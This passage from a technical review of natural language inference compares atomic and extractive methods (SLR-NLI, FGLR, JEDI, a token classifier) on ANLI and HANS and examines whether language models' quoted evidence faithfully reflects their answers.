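so the contradiction wins, as it should.

No rule this simple handles every sentence. "No animals are on the beach" entails "No dogs are on the beach" but doesn't support the span "are on the beach", so a model that judged this span correctly would reject an entailed hypothesis. Systems based on natural logic, such as the one by Feng and colleagues, deal with this by changing how labels combine after words like "no" and "not". Wu and colleagues left such rules out, partly because fewer than 5% of SNLI pairs contain an explicit quantifier.

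Large language models also lose accuracy this way. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) asked six models, the newest from 2024, to label 1,000 SNLI pairs both whole and atom by atom. Combining the atom labels by strict rules lowered the accuracy of all six, from 88.5% to 81.9% for GPT-4o and from 89.8% to 81.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

Atoms can be harder to judge than the sentences they come from, which is part of the problem. Some have odd wording, such as "The thing the person is eating is a sandwich". Others lose the link to a person in the premise, or contradict the premise less strongly than the full hypothesis did.

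Atoms may be more useful for checking an answer than for producing it. GPT-4o-mini's atom labels were consistent with its answer for the whole pair 86.8% of the time when that answer was right, but only 59.8% of the time when it was wrong. These figures imply that about a quarter of the answers that conflicted with its atom labels were wrong, compared with a tenth of all its answers.

### Splitting the premise

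In ANLI, the premise is usually a paragraph and the hypothesis a single sentence, so it makes more sense to split the premise. FGLR, released in 2023 by the group behind SLR-NLI and revised in 2024, uses GPT-3 to rewrite the premise as a list of short facts. An encoder then compares each fact with the full hypothesis.

One premise describes the history of the *Ottawa Sun*, and the hypothesis is "Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the Ottawa Sun in the late nineties". One fact on the list is that the acquisition happened in 1988, which contradicts the hypothesis. Other facts, such as the paper being a tabloid, are irrelevant to it.

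SLR-NLI's rules would fail here if the important fact supported the hypothesis, because the irrelevant facts would count as neutral and make the answer neutral. Every part of a hypothesis must hold for it to be entailed, but one fact in the premise may be enough to entail it. If one entailed atom were also enough on the hypothesis side, a premise that entailed only "a man" would be wrongly judged to entail that the man in the wetsuit had a surfboard.

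| Answer | Hypothesis split into spans (SLR-NLI) | Premise split into facts (FGLR) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The premise contradicts at least one span | At least one fact contradicts the hypothesis |
| Entailment | The premise entails every span | At least one fact entails the hypothesis and none contradicts it |
| Neutral | At least one span is neutral and none is a contradiction | No fact entails or contradicts the hypothesis |

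The default also changes. If the detectors find nothing, SLR-NLI answers "entailment" and FGLR answers "neutral".

### Missing and invented facts

If GPT-3 omits the fact that matters, FGLR has no evidence and defaults to "neutral". The same happens if the answer depends on two facts together, because the encoder processes each one separately. An invented fact can make FGLR predict a contradiction that isn't in the premise, since one contradicting fact overrides all the others.

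Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. When FGLR's developers asked GPT-3 to extend each list with anything it had missed, it also invented more facts, and accuracy on the ANLI validation set was 58.0%. Joining two independently written lists gave 58.6%. Showing GPT-3 the hypothesis and asking for one extra fact that would help to check it worked best, at 60.4%.

The extra fact can combine information from several parts of the premise, which makes up for judging facts separately. But GPT-3 then does some of the reasoning before any rule applies. What it includes in the fact could determine the answer, much as the words a selector passes on can determine a predictor's answer.

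In a review of 100 validation examples, 21% of the cases had no single fact that implied the whole hypothesis, even with this extra fact. Without it, the figure was 46%. One hypothesis was that the composer Shostakovich may have lied about his life in his book. The closest fact was that some people consider the book *Testimony* a fabrication, which left out that *Testimony* was Shostakovich's book.

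Such gaps may also train the encoder to mislabel facts. When the correct answer is entailment, training rewards it for finding a fact that entails the hypothesis, even if the list doesn't contain one. FGLR often accepted facts that only made the hypothesis likely. In a comparison with human labels on 100 examples, which didn't use the extra facts, only 24% of the facts FGLR marked as entailing the hypothesis actually entailed it. The figure was 44% for a model trained on whole premises and then applied to the facts. FGLR's answer can therefore be correct, and follow by the rules from its labels for the facts, even when the fact that decided it is labeled wrongly.

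### FGLR's results

The table compares FGLR with an ordinary full-input model, with SLR-NLI, and with a version of FGLR that uses the premise's sentences as atoms and needs no language model. All were trained on ANLI, and the scores are averages over ten runs. DeBERTa is a stronger encoder than BERT. Popovič and Färber reprint the DeBERTa scores to compare them with their own model's. ConTRoL has long passages, RTE is an older entailment dataset, and WNLI tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

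| Test set and encoder | Full-input | SLR-NLI | Sentences as atoms | FGLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, BERT-base | 48.1% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| ANLI, DeBERTa-base | 58.4% | 53.0% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| ANLI, DeBERTa-large | 68.1% | 64.1% | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| ConTRoL, DeBERTa-large | 56.0% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 52.7% |
| RTE, DeBERTa-large | 90.4% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 82.0% |
| WNLI, DeBERTa-large | 68.9% | 65.8% | 64.5% | 77.0% |

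On ANLI, FGLR beat the full-input model by about two points with the two smaller encoders and fell slightly behind with the largest. Models with traceable answers rarely come this close to models without them. However, with DeBERTa-large, sentences from the premise worked almost as well as generated facts, and readers can find those sentences immediately.

The gain on ANLI depended on training with the facts. A DeBERTa-base model trained on whole premises and then applied to the facts scored 54.9%, below the full-input model. Adding the extra fact for each hypothesis raised this to 57.4%, and training on the facts raised it to 60.7%.

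FGLR did not generalize well to ConTRoL or RTE, where it scored 3.3 and 8.4 points below the full-input model. Its 8.1-point gain on WNLI probably comes from the language model, which may replace pronouns with the names they refer to when it writes out the facts. The model trained on whole premises did even better on WNLI, at 78.7%, when given the same kind of facts.

The FGLR paper includes no test on HANS. On ANLI, FGLR's advantage over the model trained on whole premises came from telling contradiction and neutral apart, which HANS does not measure because it merges those two labels. With the labels merged on ANLI, FGLR scored 72.3% and the other model 73.7%.

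A good list of facts could make some HANS pairs easy. For "The doctor near the actor danced", it would state that the doctor danced and that the doctor was near the actor, and neither fact supports "The actor danced". But GPT-3 would have solved the grammatical problem while writing the list, and the atom labels would not show how. If GPT-3 wrote that the actor danced, the encoder would correctly find that this fact entails the hypothesis, and the rules would give a wrong answer. Popovič and Färber avoid this rewriting step by extracting the facts as spans of the premise.

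## JEDI and the token classifier that scored 33% on HANS

FGLR, described in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2024), needs a language model to write out the facts in every premise. Popovič and Färber suspected that generating the facts was unnecessary, and that such systems were robust because they judged well-defined units one at a time. Their system, JEDI (Joint Encoder for Decomposition and Inference), finds the facts as spans of the premise and labels each span. They compared it with the token classifier, which labels single words.

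JEDI and the token classifier use the same encoder, learned from the same marked passages and are about equally accurate on ANLI. On HANS, JEDI scored 76.9% and the token classifier 33.0%. No other study compares extractive designs on HANS so directly. Reliance on word overlap alone doesn't explain the token classifier's score, because half of the HANS examples are entailments and a model that always predicted entailment would score 50%.

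### How a language model marked the premises

Both models need training data in which the relevant parts of the premise are marked, and ANLI has no such marks. Popovič and Färber used a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to add them. It received the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, and only had to copy out the passages that supported or contradicted the hypothesis. The prompt included one worked example, about trolleybuses in Parma, in which the hypothesis is that the system has over two urban routes and the passage to highlight is "the system presently comprises four urban routes". Neutral pairs got no marks.

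Supplying the label lets a model that is only moderately good at NLI produce useful marks. But because the model is always given a label to justify, it will probably mark something even if the label is wrong or no single passage justifies it.

To check the marks, Popovič and Färber annotated 100 ANLI training pairs by hand, half of them entailments and half contradictions. The average overlap (IOU) between the model's marks and theirs was 69%, though the two matched exactly in at most 30% of cases. They had used the same 100 pairs to choose among 15 language models and 20 prompts, so 69% is probably slightly too high.

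They then marked seven more datasets in the same way. The resulting corpus, SYRP (Synthetic Rationales for Premises), has about 1.5 million pairs, of which about 990,000 have marks. The marks narrow down long premises more than short ones. They cover 19% of an average ANLI premise, which has 54 words, but 61% of an average e-SNLI premise, which has 13. The experiments with JEDI and the token classifier use only the ANLI part.

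### Labels for single words

The token classifier labels each word of the premise as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant, then applies a strict rule to those labels to get its answer.

In the Parma example, the classifier should label "the system presently comprises four urban routes" as supporting and everything else as irrelevant, which gives "entailment". If it also labelled the single word "1953" as contradicting, the answer would change to "contradiction", no matter how many words supported the hypothesis.

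The token classifier also helped create JEDI's training data. JEDI has to learn where facts begin and end, including facts unrelated to the hypothesis. Popovič and Färber took the facts a language model had generated for FGLR and gave each one to the token classifier as if it were a hypothesis. The words the classifier labelled as supporting became the span for that fact. If it labelled none, they discarded the fact because the language model might have made it up.

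### Labels for spans

JEDI reads the premise and hypothesis together in one pass of the encoder. This produces a vector e_i for each word of the premise, a vector c for the marker at the start of the input and a vector s for the separator after the premise. JEDI first labels the input as a whole:

P(x | c, s) = σ(Σ_m c_mᵀ W_(x,m) tanh(s_m) + b_x)

Here x is one of the three labels, and σ turns the score into a probability. The formula splits c and s into k parts and compares matching parts through a learned matrix W_(x,m). With vectors of length d, this takes d²/k weights per label instead of d².

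If the whole-input label is neutral, JEDI stops and outputs "neutral". Otherwise it looks for facts. A 54-word premise contains 1,485 possible spans, so JEDI first finds words that are likely to start a fact and then pairs them with possible end words:

P(start at i) = σ(w · e_i + b)

P(span from i to j) = σ(u · v_ij + b′)

where v_ij is a vector computed from e_i and e_j. To label a span, JEDI uses the whole-input formula again, with a second vector computed from e_i and e_j in place of s.

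The training targets follow FGLR's logic. In an entailed pair, the marked spans count as entailment and all others as neutral. In a neutral pair, every span is neutral. In a contradicted pair, the marked spans count as contradiction, and the other fact spans are left out of training because some may agree with the hypothesis.

At test time, JEDI outputs "entailment" or "contradiction" only if the whole-input label and at least one span agree on it.

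| Whole-input label | Labels of the spans | JEDI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Not checked | Neutral |
| Entailment | At least one entailment | Entailment |
| Entailment | No entailment | Neutral |
| Contradiction | At least one contradiction | Contradiction |
| Contradiction | No contradiction | Neutral |

This rule tolerates more errors than the rule for single words. If the whole-input label is entailment and one span supports it, a mistaken contradiction label on a second span does not affect the result.

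Popovič and Färber call JEDI's predictions faithfully interpretable because each one can be traced to a span. That is true of entailment and contradiction predictions, but a neutral prediction often has no span behind it. The spans also have limited influence, since they can only confirm the whole-input label or change it to "neutral". The vectors for a span's first and last words contain information from the rest of the input, as does c. A span's label may therefore partly reflect the whole input, which is the objection that Feng and colleagues raised against BERT.

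### Equal on ANLI, 44 points apart on HANS

The table gives accuracies for models that use DeBERTa-large as the encoder and were trained on ANLI. The sentence version of JEDI uses the premise's sentences as its spans. The HANS figures come from one model of each kind, chosen for its accuracy on ANLI's development set. The other figures are averages over ten runs.

| Model | ANLI | HANS | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI |
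|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-input | 68.1% | 79.1% | 56.0% | 90.4% | 68.9% |
| JEDI, sentence version | 67.9% | 83.1% | 57.6% | 90.6% | 67.8% |
| JEDI | 65.6% | 76.9% | 54.3% | 87.7% | 73.7% |
| Token classifier | 65.8% | 33.0% | 46.3% | 88.8% | 65.3% |

JEDI and the token classifier score within half a point of each other on all three rounds of ANLI. A developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to prefer JEDI, and might choose the token classifier because its explanations are more detailed.

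JEDI's lead over the token classifier on HANS is far too large to be an accident of one training run. It also appears with the smaller DeBERTa-base, where JEDI scored 75.0% and the token classifier 31.6%. The smaller differences in the HANS column are less certain, because HANS scores can vary by several points between runs or training programs. For example, the sentence version beat the full-input model by four points.

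JEDI does reasonably well for a system that needs no language model at test time. On ANLI, it scores 1.5 points above SLR-NLI, which splits the hypothesis into spans, and 2.1 points below FGLR. It beats FGLR on RTE and ConTRoL. But it scores below the full-input model on HANS and every other dataset in the table except WNLI, so these results don't show that extracting facts makes a model more robust than an ordinary classifier.

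On ConTRoL, JEDI is 8.0 points ahead of the token classifier with DeBERTa-large but 0.2 points behind with DeBERTa-base (49.3% against 49.5%), so Popovič and Färber are only partly right that JEDI also "consistently outperforms" the token classifier on ConTRoL and WNLI. The ConTRoL scores are also less settled than the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Popovič and Färber reported 46.3% for JEDI with DeBERTa-base, which would have put it three points behind.

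On WNLI, JEDI beats the token classifier by 8.4 points with the large encoder and 2.8 with the base one. But WNLI's development set has only 71 pairs, so if the scores come from that set, the larger gap amounts to six pairs. *WANLI* (2022), which introduced another NLI dataset, combined WNLI's training and development sets to get more statistical power. On RTE, the token classifier beats JEDI by 1.1 points with the large encoder.

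### What a score of 33% implies

Popovič and Färber take the HANS result as evidence that JEDI relies less on "shallow heuristics" than the token classifier does. They add that the token classifier's low score fits earlier findings about training on extractive rationales. But a model that followed the HANS heuristics perfectly would always answer "entailment" and score 50%, which is 17 points higher than the token classifier's score.

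Write a for its accuracy on entailed pairs and b for its accuracy on non-entailed pairs. Half of HANS is entailed, so

(a + b) / 2 = 0.33, and therefore a + b = 0.66

Neither accuracy can be higher than 66%, so the classifier got at least 34% of the entailed pairs wrong and at least 34% of the non-entailed pairs wrong. It answered "entailment" on a share a of the entailed pairs. On the non-entailed pairs, the share was

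1 − b = 1 − (0.66 − a) = a + 0.34

It answered "entailment" 34 percentage points more often when that was wrong than when it was right. The table shows three of the ways this could happen.

| Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs | "Entailment" answers on entailed pairs | "Entailment" answers on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
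| 0% | 66% | 0% | 34% |

None of these resembles a model that relies on word overlap. In the original tests by McCoy and colleagues, all four models labelled almost all entailed pairs correctly. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) found the same with RoBERTa-large, whose median accuracy on entailed HANS pairs was at least 90% even when it was trained only on the study's own small datasets.

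A model that followed overlap on some pairs and guessed on the rest would also score about 50%, and using grammar correctly on any pairs would raise its score. To score well below 50%, a model must respond to a difference between the two kinds of pair and tend to assign their labels the wrong way round.

### Why the score might be so low

The rule that turns word labels into an answer is a plausible cause of the low score on HANS, because one wrong label can make the answer wrong for both entailed and non-entailed pairs. "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but a single contradicting label, say on "was", would make the answer "contradiction". "The senator near the lawyer danced" neither entails nor contradicts "The lawyer danced", so the classifier must label every word of the premise as irrelevant, even though the premise contains the exact words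 of the hypothesis. One supporting label on "danced" would make the answer "entailment".

This could explain why both accuracies are low, but not why they add up to less than 100%. If wrong labels were equally common in both kinds of pair, the classifier would predict "entailment" equally often on both and score 50%.

Huang's tests of strict rules show the harm such a rule does on its own. The encoder that recognised only 20.7% of the entailed three-fact hypotheses never answered "entailment" wrongly. HANS gives equal weight to entailment and non-entailment, so the same results would score (20.7% + 100%) / 2 there, or about 60%. A rule that lets one contradiction decide the label makes a model too cautious about entailment, but this does not push the score below 50%.

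Random labelling errors would also affect fewer pairs in HANS, because its premises are short. Suppose that each word had the same independent chance of wrongly being labelled as contradicting, and that these labels caused 10% of entailed pairs with 54-word premises, the ANLI average, to be misclassified. They would then cause fewer than 2% of entailed pairs with nine-word premises, about the HANS average, to be misclassified. The errors on HANS must therefore be more systematic.

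Another kind of shortcut could produce systematic errors. For example, a model that checks whether the nouns come in the same order in both sentences would wrongly reject "The judge was paid by the actor" as support for "The actor paid the judge", and wrongly accept "The actor was paid by the judge". So Popovič and Färber could be right that the classifier uses a shallow pattern, but it would have to be a different pattern from those that HANS was built to detect, and it would have to affect many kinds of sentence. To score 33% overall, the classifier would need to get about ten of the thirty templates entirely wrong if it scored 50% on the rest.

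HANS may also be too different from the classifier's training text. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) explains its own model's low HANS scores this way. That model estimates how likely a text is under each label. Its training sentences often had 20 or 30 tokens and shared only one or two, while HANS sentences are short and share nearly all their tokens. The token classifier faced a similar change, because it learned to pick out about a fifth of a paragraph, but nearly the whole premise is relevant in an entailed passive from HANS.

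However, unfamiliar input would normally make a model's answers less informative, which moves the score towards 50%. The full-input model trained on the same ANLI pairs and scored 79.1%, so the training text can't be the whole explanation either. Unless the fault is in the scoring, the problem must involve how the token classifier learns or combines labels for single words.

The scoring is somewhat suspect because HANS has two labels and the models have three. The standard method counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment, but Popovič and Färber don't explain how they converted the labels. If only "neutral" counted, every "contradiction" answer would be wrong, and random guessing among the three labels would score 33.3%, close to the token classifier's 33.0% and 31.6%. Reversing the two HANS labels could also produce such a score, and the true accuracy with the large encoder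 would then be 67.0%.

The similarity may be a coincidence. RTE also has two labels, and the token classifier scored 88.8% there, so its labels were converted sensibly at least once. The other models' HANS scores look normal. A scoring error would have to be specific to the token classifier on HANS, or affect mainly that model because it predicts "contradiction" more often than the others.

The paper doesn't break down the HANS scores by label, heuristic or template. Counting how often the token classifier gives each of its three answers, separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs, would rule out most of these explanations without any new training. Until someone does this, the score is good evidence that something went badly wrong on HANS but weak evidence that word overlap was the cause.

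### Which part of JEDI makes the difference

Popovič and Färber also tested JEDI with parts removed or replaced, again with DeBERTa-large.

| Version | ANLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Full JEDI | 65.6% | 76.9% |
| Whole-input label only | 68.2% | 80.1% |
| Span labels only | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Ordinary loss for the labels | 65.3% | 74.5% |
| Token classifier | 65.8% | 33.0% |

When JEDI uses only its whole-input label, it is an ordinary classifier and scores close to the full-input model. Adding the spans gave the reader something to check but lowered the HANS score by 3.2 points. Under JEDI's rules, the spans can only turn an answer into "neutral", so on HANS they can turn "entailment" into non-entailment but never the reverse. If both scores come from the same trained model, the spans removed about 960 more correct entailments than incorrect ones.

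The version of JEDI with only span labels is the fairest comparison with the token classifier, because neither has a whole-input label. It scored 40 points higher than the token classifier on HANS but 6 points lower on ANLI. So the whole-input label can't explain JEDI's advantage on HANS. Choosing between these two models by their ANLI scores would have favored the token classifier, which fails on HANS.

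The loss function doesn't explain the advantage either. JEDI normally uses a loss designed for data in which one label is much more common than the others, as "neutral" is among fact spans. Replacing it with an ordinary loss lowered JEDI's HANS score by only 2.4 points.

That leaves the unit of judgement as the most likely cause, though the comparison doesn't fully isolate it. JEDI was also trained on the extra spans for irrelevant facts, and it labels each span by comparing it with c, the vector that represents the whole input, which the token classifier doesn't do explicitly. Adding both to the token classifier would make the test cleaner.

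The sentence version's 83.1% can't show a benefit from splitting the text, because HANS premises are single sentences, so the only span is the entire premise. The score therefore doesn't support Popovič and Färber's suggestion that some of the robustness comes from judging spans separately, and not just from dividing the premise into facts. In effect, this version classifies the whole input twice and answers "entailment" only if both classifications agree. Its score may show that a second classification helps when overlap biases the model toward entailment.

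Splitting the premise into facts may help full JEDI little on HANS for a related reason. If it correctly treats "The senator near the lawyer danced" as one fact, it also judges the whole premise at once. If it instead extracts "the lawyer danced" as a fact, it has the same problem as a select-then-predict model that drops "The senator near". Popovič and Färber don't report which spans JEDI extracted from HANS, so we don't know how often either happens.

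### Follow-up work in 2026

No one appears to have published a replication of the HANS comparison by December 2026. The closest later work is Huang's Atomic-SNLI, which splits hypotheses instead of premises and does not test on HANS. It tests whether a model benefits from training on the units it will judge. Huang trained three small encoders either on whole SNLI hypotheses or on single facts, then had each judge hypotheses fact by fact. Training on facts raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points on hypotheses with two facts and by 7.4 to 10.1 points on those with three.

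The same training lowered accuracy by 12 to 24 points on hypotheses with four facts, but there were only 25 of these, so the drop is only three to six hypotheses. The three-fact result is more reliable because it is based on 149 hypotheses. It suggests that the choice of unit affects what a model learns as well as how it combines its labels. That fits the gap between JEDI and the token classifier, although Huang's encoders all judged complete statements rather than single words.

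## Large language models asked to quote their evidence

JEDI and the token classifier are encoders trained on labelled NLI pairs. A large language model can attempt the task from a prompt alone, and the prompt can also ask it to quote the words that support its answer. The quote has the same form as any other extractive rationale, but nothing in the model's design ensures that the answer is based on it.

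### Language models on HANS

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and three Mistral models on five benchmarks, including HANS and ANLI. Each prompt listed the labels as lettered options, and the letter with the highest probability counted as the answer. Without solved examples in the prompt, all six models did poorly on HANS and ANLI. One example helped a lot, and adding more than three or four made little difference. Larger models did better within each family. The best scores were between 80% and 90% on some benchmarks, but no model got above 70% on the third and hardest round of ANLI.

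Madaan and colleagues also trained two Llama-style models from scratch. After 2 trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored at chance on HANS. They found almost no HANS sentences in the training text, so memorisation is unlikely to inflate HANS scores.

Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o on HANS in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, and it got 82% right both with no examples and with five. BERT-base, which they trained on MNLI, scored 52% and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. Honda and Oka measured 88.1% for GPT-4o, so the choice of prompt and examples may change the score by several points.

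Some of GPT-4o's remaining errors on HANS were the familiar one of accepting hypotheses it should have rejected. When Min and colleagues added a formal description of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The descriptions made GPT-4o reject 1,759 more hypotheses on HANS and 2,274 more on MNLI. These figures imply that most of the extra rejections were right on HANS and wrong on MNLI, so a general shift towards rejecting hypotheses raised the HANS score without any better grasp of grammar.

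The best published HANS scores are just under 90%, from models released in 2024 and early 2025, while the linguists in the original study averaged 97%, so the published scores do not show that HANS is solved. Nobody appears to have published a score for a frontier model from 2026. The strongest current models probably no longer fail on such simple sentences, but that is a guess until someone reports their accuracy on entailment and non-entailment separately.

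Language models still made mistakes on more complex grammar in 2025. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether models understand clauses nested inside one another, like the one in its title. On the hardest questions about deeply nested sentences with plausible content, Claude got 18.0% right when it answered directly and 58.8% when it reasoned first.

### NLI tests that still separate models

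*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), the newest broad comparison, tested eight language models on older benchmarks and on 316 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Half of the new pairs imitate MNLI. The instructions for the other half ruled out the best-known clues in the hypothesis, such as negation in contradictions. The table shows accuracy, with ANLI averaged over its three rounds.

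| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI | New pairs without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 88.8% | 77.9% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 91.3% | 75.2% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 63.6% | 93.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 90.6% | 61.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% | 96.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 80.9% | 55.6% | 98.0% |
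| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 87.0% | 51.4% | 94.6% |

ANLI separates these models best, with a range of 26 points, while the new pairs barely separate them. MNLI also has a wide range, but its ranking is strange, with a 7-billion-parameter model well ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is partly because some models favour one answer whatever the input, which lowers their accuracy. Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and it was tested on just the first 400 items of each older benchmark. The list includes no model from Anthropic or Google and nothing newer than GPT-4o from OpenAI, so it probably understates what the best models can do on ANLI.

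MNLI has another problem when it is used to test the largest models. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had got "wrong" and found some ambiguity in every one. In one, the premise says that Cuba "wouldn't like" being annexed and the hypothesis calls annexing it a great idea. The official label is contradiction, the model answered neutral, and 31 of 100 human annotators agreed with the model.

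The new pairs also show that current models still use clues in the hypothesis when they are available. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With chance at 33%, a model that falls from 90% to 70% has an R of 65%. Without nouns, the eight models had an R of 50% to 75% on the pairs that imitate MNLI and 37% to 57% on the pairs without clues. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the seven models tested had a higher R on the pairs without clues (62% to 74%) than on the pairs that imitate MNLI (42% to 59%). Memorisation can't explain this pattern, since no model could have seen these pairs before. The models can evidently draw the inference without clues, but this doesn't stop them from using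 clues.

The evidence on word overlap is weaker. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B did best on the figurative-language datasets in which premise and hypothesis were most alike, but those datasets may also differ in other ways.

### How to ask for a quote

Models are commonly asked for a quote either in a separate prompt after they give a label or in the same prompt as the label. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) first asked a model for its label, then gave it a second prompt that contained the label and asked for the most important words in the input. One version of the second prompt left the number of words open, and the other asked for as many as the human annotators had marked. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used a single prompt that asked for a label, then evidence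 copied word for word from the input, then a short explanation.

In an e-SNLI example from Fayyaz and colleagues, the premise describes five children playing soccer and the hypothesis describes ten children playing. The annotator marked "five" and "ten". Mistral-7B chose "five children" and "ten children", GPT-4 Turbo chose "children" and "ten", and Llama-3-8B chose "children" and "playing", which appear in both sentences.

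Five models were told how many words to pick from each of 300 e-SNLI test pairs, and their choices were compared with the words people had marked. GPT-4 Turbo reached an F1 of 52.5, the other four models scored between 40 and 46, and random words scored 26.5. The models therefore pick some of the same words as people, but even the best reached only about half of full agreement.

### Masking the quoted words

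The usual test of a quote's faithfulness works like comprehensiveness: mask the quoted words and see whether the answer changes.

Fayyaz and colleagues could not run this test properly on the models as released. Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B scored only 31% to 38% on e-SNLI, close to chance. Masking every word of the input never changed an answer from Mistral or Llama-2, because both kept predicting the same label. The researchers therefore trained all three models on 5,000 e-SNLI pairs and repeated the test. The table shows how often masking changed the trained models' answers. In every row but the last, the number of masked words was capped at the number people had marked.

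| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model named | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Random words | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Words with the largest gradients | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| Words people marked | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| All words | 68.7% | 57.3% | 81.3% |

Two of the three models named words that mattered less than words chosen at random. Words selected using gradient scores, which come from the model's internals, mattered nearly as much as the words people marked.

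The comparison is a little unfair to the quotes because the models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the input, so fewer words may have been removed than in the random condition. With 300 pairs, Llama-3's six-point shortfall could also be chance, though Mistral's eleven-point shortfall is less likely to be. Training on labels also seems to have damaged Llama-3's ability to explain its answers, since its agreement with human marks fell from 43.1 to 30.0. The result is a reason for caution about small models fine-tuned for a task, but it may not generalize to a stronger model that needs no such training.

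Banerjee and colleagues avoided the fine-tuning by using newer models that could already do the task. From the prompt alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.7% on English e-SNLI and Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.1%. The next table shows how often their answers changed when the quotes were removed and when only the quotes remained.

| Dataset and model | Quotes masked | Everything else masked |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7% | 68.8% |
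| e-SNLI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% | 38.2% |
| FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1% | 30.7% |

The 65.7% is weaker evidence that Qwen relied on its quotes than it appears, because keeping only the quotes changed slightly more answers than removing them did. If the quotes held what the model needed, keeping only them should have preserved most of its answers. The main results also don't include a comparison with masking random words, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed whichever words were masked.

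### Accurate quotes that the answer does not need

In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, the Hindi premise means that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house, and the hypothesis is that she used an umbrella because of the rain. When asked for an explanation in Hindi, Qwen quoted both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and masking them changed its answer from entailment to neutral. When asked for an explanation in English, Qwen quoted only the part about the rain. A reader would probably accept this quote, which is in the text and supports the hypothesis, but masking it left Qwen's answer at entailment.

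This was typical. Asking for an English explanation always lowered the share of answers that changed when the quotes were removed, across four languages, three tasks and both models, although accuracy changed by less than one point. On e-SNLI, agreement with human marks rose in six of the eight comparisons. An auditor who judged the quotes by how sensible they looked could therefore prefer quotes that had less effect on the answers.

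In both studies the model gives its label before it produces the quote, so it can choose words that fit the label, regardless of what led to it. A developer could make the final prediction depend on the quote by passing only the quoted words to a second model, as a select-then-predict design does. The e-SNLI results suggest that this would work badly without further training, because Qwen kept its answer only 31% of the time when it saw only its own quotes, which is about the rate expected from guessing among three labels.

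A model can sometimes answer correctly without the text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave six models 1,519 yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, with and without the passages that contain the evidence. Without the passages, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had learned the answers in training. Such a model could quote the right sentence as evidence even if the passage had little influence on its answer. Fact checking has the same problem whenever the claim is about something well known.

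However, a model may have used its quote even if removing the quote doesn't change the answer. If a premise supports the hypothesis in two places, the model may have used both, and the remaining one can be enough for the same answer.

### Masked text is unfamiliar text

A changed answer can also mislead, because a model may respond to the gaps in the text instead of the missing evidence. Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the noun deletions show how large it can be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of intact MNLI pairs and to 87% of pairs without nouns. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to at least 96%. If masking pushes a model towards "neutral", most entailments and contradictions will change label whichever words are hidden.

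Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all the altered items before picking the highest-scoring answer. On MNLI without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears to keep only 22% of its above-chance accuracy when raw answers are used, but it keeps 49% with the correction. The studies that test quotes by masking text could use the same correction wherever the model's answer probabilities are available.

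Another approach is to warn the model that the sentence can contain redacted words and show it how they are marked, as *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) does in its SNLI prompts. This makes the gaps less confusing, but the model still has to answer from incomplete text.

The amount of text removed also needs to be equal. Sun tested explanations of a T5 model on e-SNLI that link a span of the premise to a span of the hypothesis. On Sun's scale, where a higher score means that the removed text mattered more, these linked spans scored 4.82 and highlighted single words scored 3.81. But randomly chosen linked spans also scored higher than the single words, at 4.19, probably because spans remove more text. The fair measure is therefore each type's lead over its own random baseline, which is 0.63 for linked spans and 1.25 for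 single words.

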